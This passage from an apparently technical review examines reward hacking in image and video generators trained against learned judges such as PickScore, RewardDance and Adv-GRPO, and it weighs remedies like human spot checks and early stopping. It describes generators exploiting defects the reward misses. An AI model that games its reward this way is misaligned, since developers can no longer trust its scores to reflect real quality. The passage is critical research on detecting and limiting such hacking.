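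However, this test doesn't cover the questions. A language model also drafted those, along with the expected answers, before experts checked them. If the experts missed a wrong expected answer, a judge with the same misconception would score well. Having different models write the questions, or people write some of them, would test for this.

PhyMetric also proposes a human ceiling, the accuracy of the majority answer among its annotators, but its results tables don't include one. It wouldn't be a true ceiling, because people who watched the hovering apple would answer "no" and lose a mark, while a judge that relied on the prior would gain one. Agreement between two separate groups of annotators would be a better limit to compare with the best judge's 0.293.

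### A larger judge and the spread of its scores

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, made the judge bigger and kept its task simple. They built reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters on InternVL. The judge receives the prompt, a reference image and a new image, and the reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The references are the best of several images the generator made earlier for the same prompt.

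People then checked how well the trained generators followed their prompts:

| Reward model's size | Accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

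People preferred the trained version of the video generator Seedance 1.0 by a margin of 28 percentage points with the smallest judge and 49 with the largest. Giving the judge a reference image for comparison also helped a little. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, FLUX.1-dev scored 71.6 without a reference and 73.0 with one.

These are solid gains in following the prompt, which VLMs already judge relatively well. Wu and colleagues leave motion and aesthetics to later work and don't report whether larger judges reduce malformed hands or flicker.

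Wu and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that their large reward models resist hacking. As proof, they cite the wide spread of the large models' scores late in training, when the small models' scores had converged. They reason that a hacked generator collapses into producing similar images that all score highly.

But a wide spread doesn't rule out hacking. Suppose a defect adds b to the judge's score, and a share p of the images have it. The defect then contributes

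$$b^2\,p(1-p)$$

to the variance. If the defect spreads from 1% of images to 50%, this contribution becomes 25 times larger. It shrinks again only once most images have the defect, so a developer could see a healthy spread while hacking was well under way. Nor does a narrow spread prove hacking, because a generator that satisfied every prompt would earn uniformly high scores from a perfect judge.

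Differences in confidence also distort the comparison between judges. One judge might score two images 0.45 and 0.55, while a more confident one scores the same pair 0.1 and 0.9, so its scores vary more even though the images are the same. Wu and colleagues also measure variance over windows of 1,000 training steps, so their figure includes differences between prompts and any rise in the average score.

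A steady spread in the judge's scores shows that it hasn't begun giving everything the same score. A researcher could check whether the images are still varied by having one independent judge score the output from every run. To detect hacking, people would have to look for defects that the reward doesn't measure.

### A judge that keeps learning

All the judges described so far stay fixed while the generator trains. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce Adv-GRPO, which updates the judge along with the generator. The judge learns to give high scores to a set of reference images and low scores to the generator's latest output. The reference images come from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than from photographs. When the judge starts from PickScore, the method retrains it only when generated images score higher on average than the references, which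 Mao and colleagues treat as a warning of hacking.

The appeal of the method is that the penalty for a defect can grow as the defect spreads. Ideally, the judge's score for an image x would approach

$$R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are how often such an image occurs among the references and among the generator's images. Suppose 2% of the references have a malformed hand, and hands are the only difference that matters:

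| Generator's images with the defect | Score with the defect | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.66 |

This judge penalises malformed hands more heavily as they become more common in the generator's images, provided its encoder registers them, whereas a fixed judge that misses them will keep missing them. The penalty disappears when malformed hands are only as common in the generator's images as in the references, and the judge rewards them when they are less common than that.

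In November 2025, Mao and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3. Twelve expert evaluators made 12,000 judgements across ten comparisons. Their "quality" rating covers artifacts, distortions and coherent structure, so it measures the defects at issue more closely than most human ratings do.

| Reward used in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | What people judged | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
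| Updated PickScore | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Updated PickScore | Untrained generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Updated judge built on DINO | Untrained generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| Updated judge built on DINO | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The first row is the best evidence for updating the judge. The two generators had almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, but people clearly preferred the one trained against the updated version. The updated PickScore still kept some bias, and training with it made quality worse than the untrained generator's. The version built on DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, improved quality, aesthetics and faithfulness to the prompt.

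On the readable-text task, people preferred Adv-GRPO's aesthetics to Flow-GRPO's 85.3% of the time. Mao and colleagues got that result with a fixed text-reading score plus similarity to a reference image, not with an updated judge. Here too, the trained generator's aesthetics were slightly worse than the untrained one's.

The KL penalty worked less well in their experiments than in the original *Flow-GRPO* experiments. With the penalty, PickScore rose only from 21.70 before training to 21.84, so it prevented most of the gain. They report that a penalty that is too strong blocks improvement, while one that is too weak allows hacking.

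The drawback of learning from references is that the generator comes to resemble them in every respect the judge can detect. Mao and colleagues use this on purpose to teach the generator anime and science-fiction styles. In the same way, the generator would pick up Qwen-Image's traits, good and bad. The judge might also rely on traces that people can't see, as detectors of generated images do.

### Does the defect only move?

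The main objection to all these repairs is that a better judge may only change which defect the generator exploits. If the judge learns to count fingers, the generator may start producing malformed teeth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes supports this objection where attributes compete for resources. LongCat-Video's developers had a similar problem when the reward they added to restore motion favoured certain colours, and they had to switch it to grayscale.

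A repair can be worthwhile without being complete. People preferred the images obtained with the updated PickScore even though some of its bias remained. Repairs also differ in which failures they can correct. Training judges against the two modes of perceptual judgment bias reduced anchoring more than misperception, and pairwise comparison can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost from both images. Further optimisation can still exploit the failures that a repair leaves.

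Periodic human checks are the most general remedy, because raters don't have to know in advance which defect will appear. A rater can watch 100 six-second clips in ten minutes, and a new defect that affects 5% of clips has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in that sample. If it affects 1% of clips, the chance is 63%. Such checks can work: in Mao and colleagues' study, human ratings revealed a loss of quality while PickScore was rising. But those raters judged finished generators. The study of code-drawn animations collected ratings during training but found no clear hacking to correct, so direct evidence that regular checks lead to better generators is still missing.

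Retraining the judge on the generator's newest outputs addresses the drift that Gao and colleagues blame for much of the decline in their experiments. Adv-GRPO is encouraging evidence that this helps with images. However, it labels each image by its source, and no one marks what is wrong, so updating the judge won't remove a defect that is equally common in the references and the new images. Having people label the newest outputs would avoid that problem but cost more, and the judge would still need an input and an encoder that preserve the defect.

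Stopping training early limits the damage from defects that no one has identified. It would have kept Hong and colleagues' smaller image generator from collapsing when trained on HPS. If the reward favours the wrong clips from the first step, as with the nearly motionless dancer, stopping early reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. The developer also has to know when to stop, which human ratings at regular intervals can show, because the reward may keep rising even as the output gets worse.
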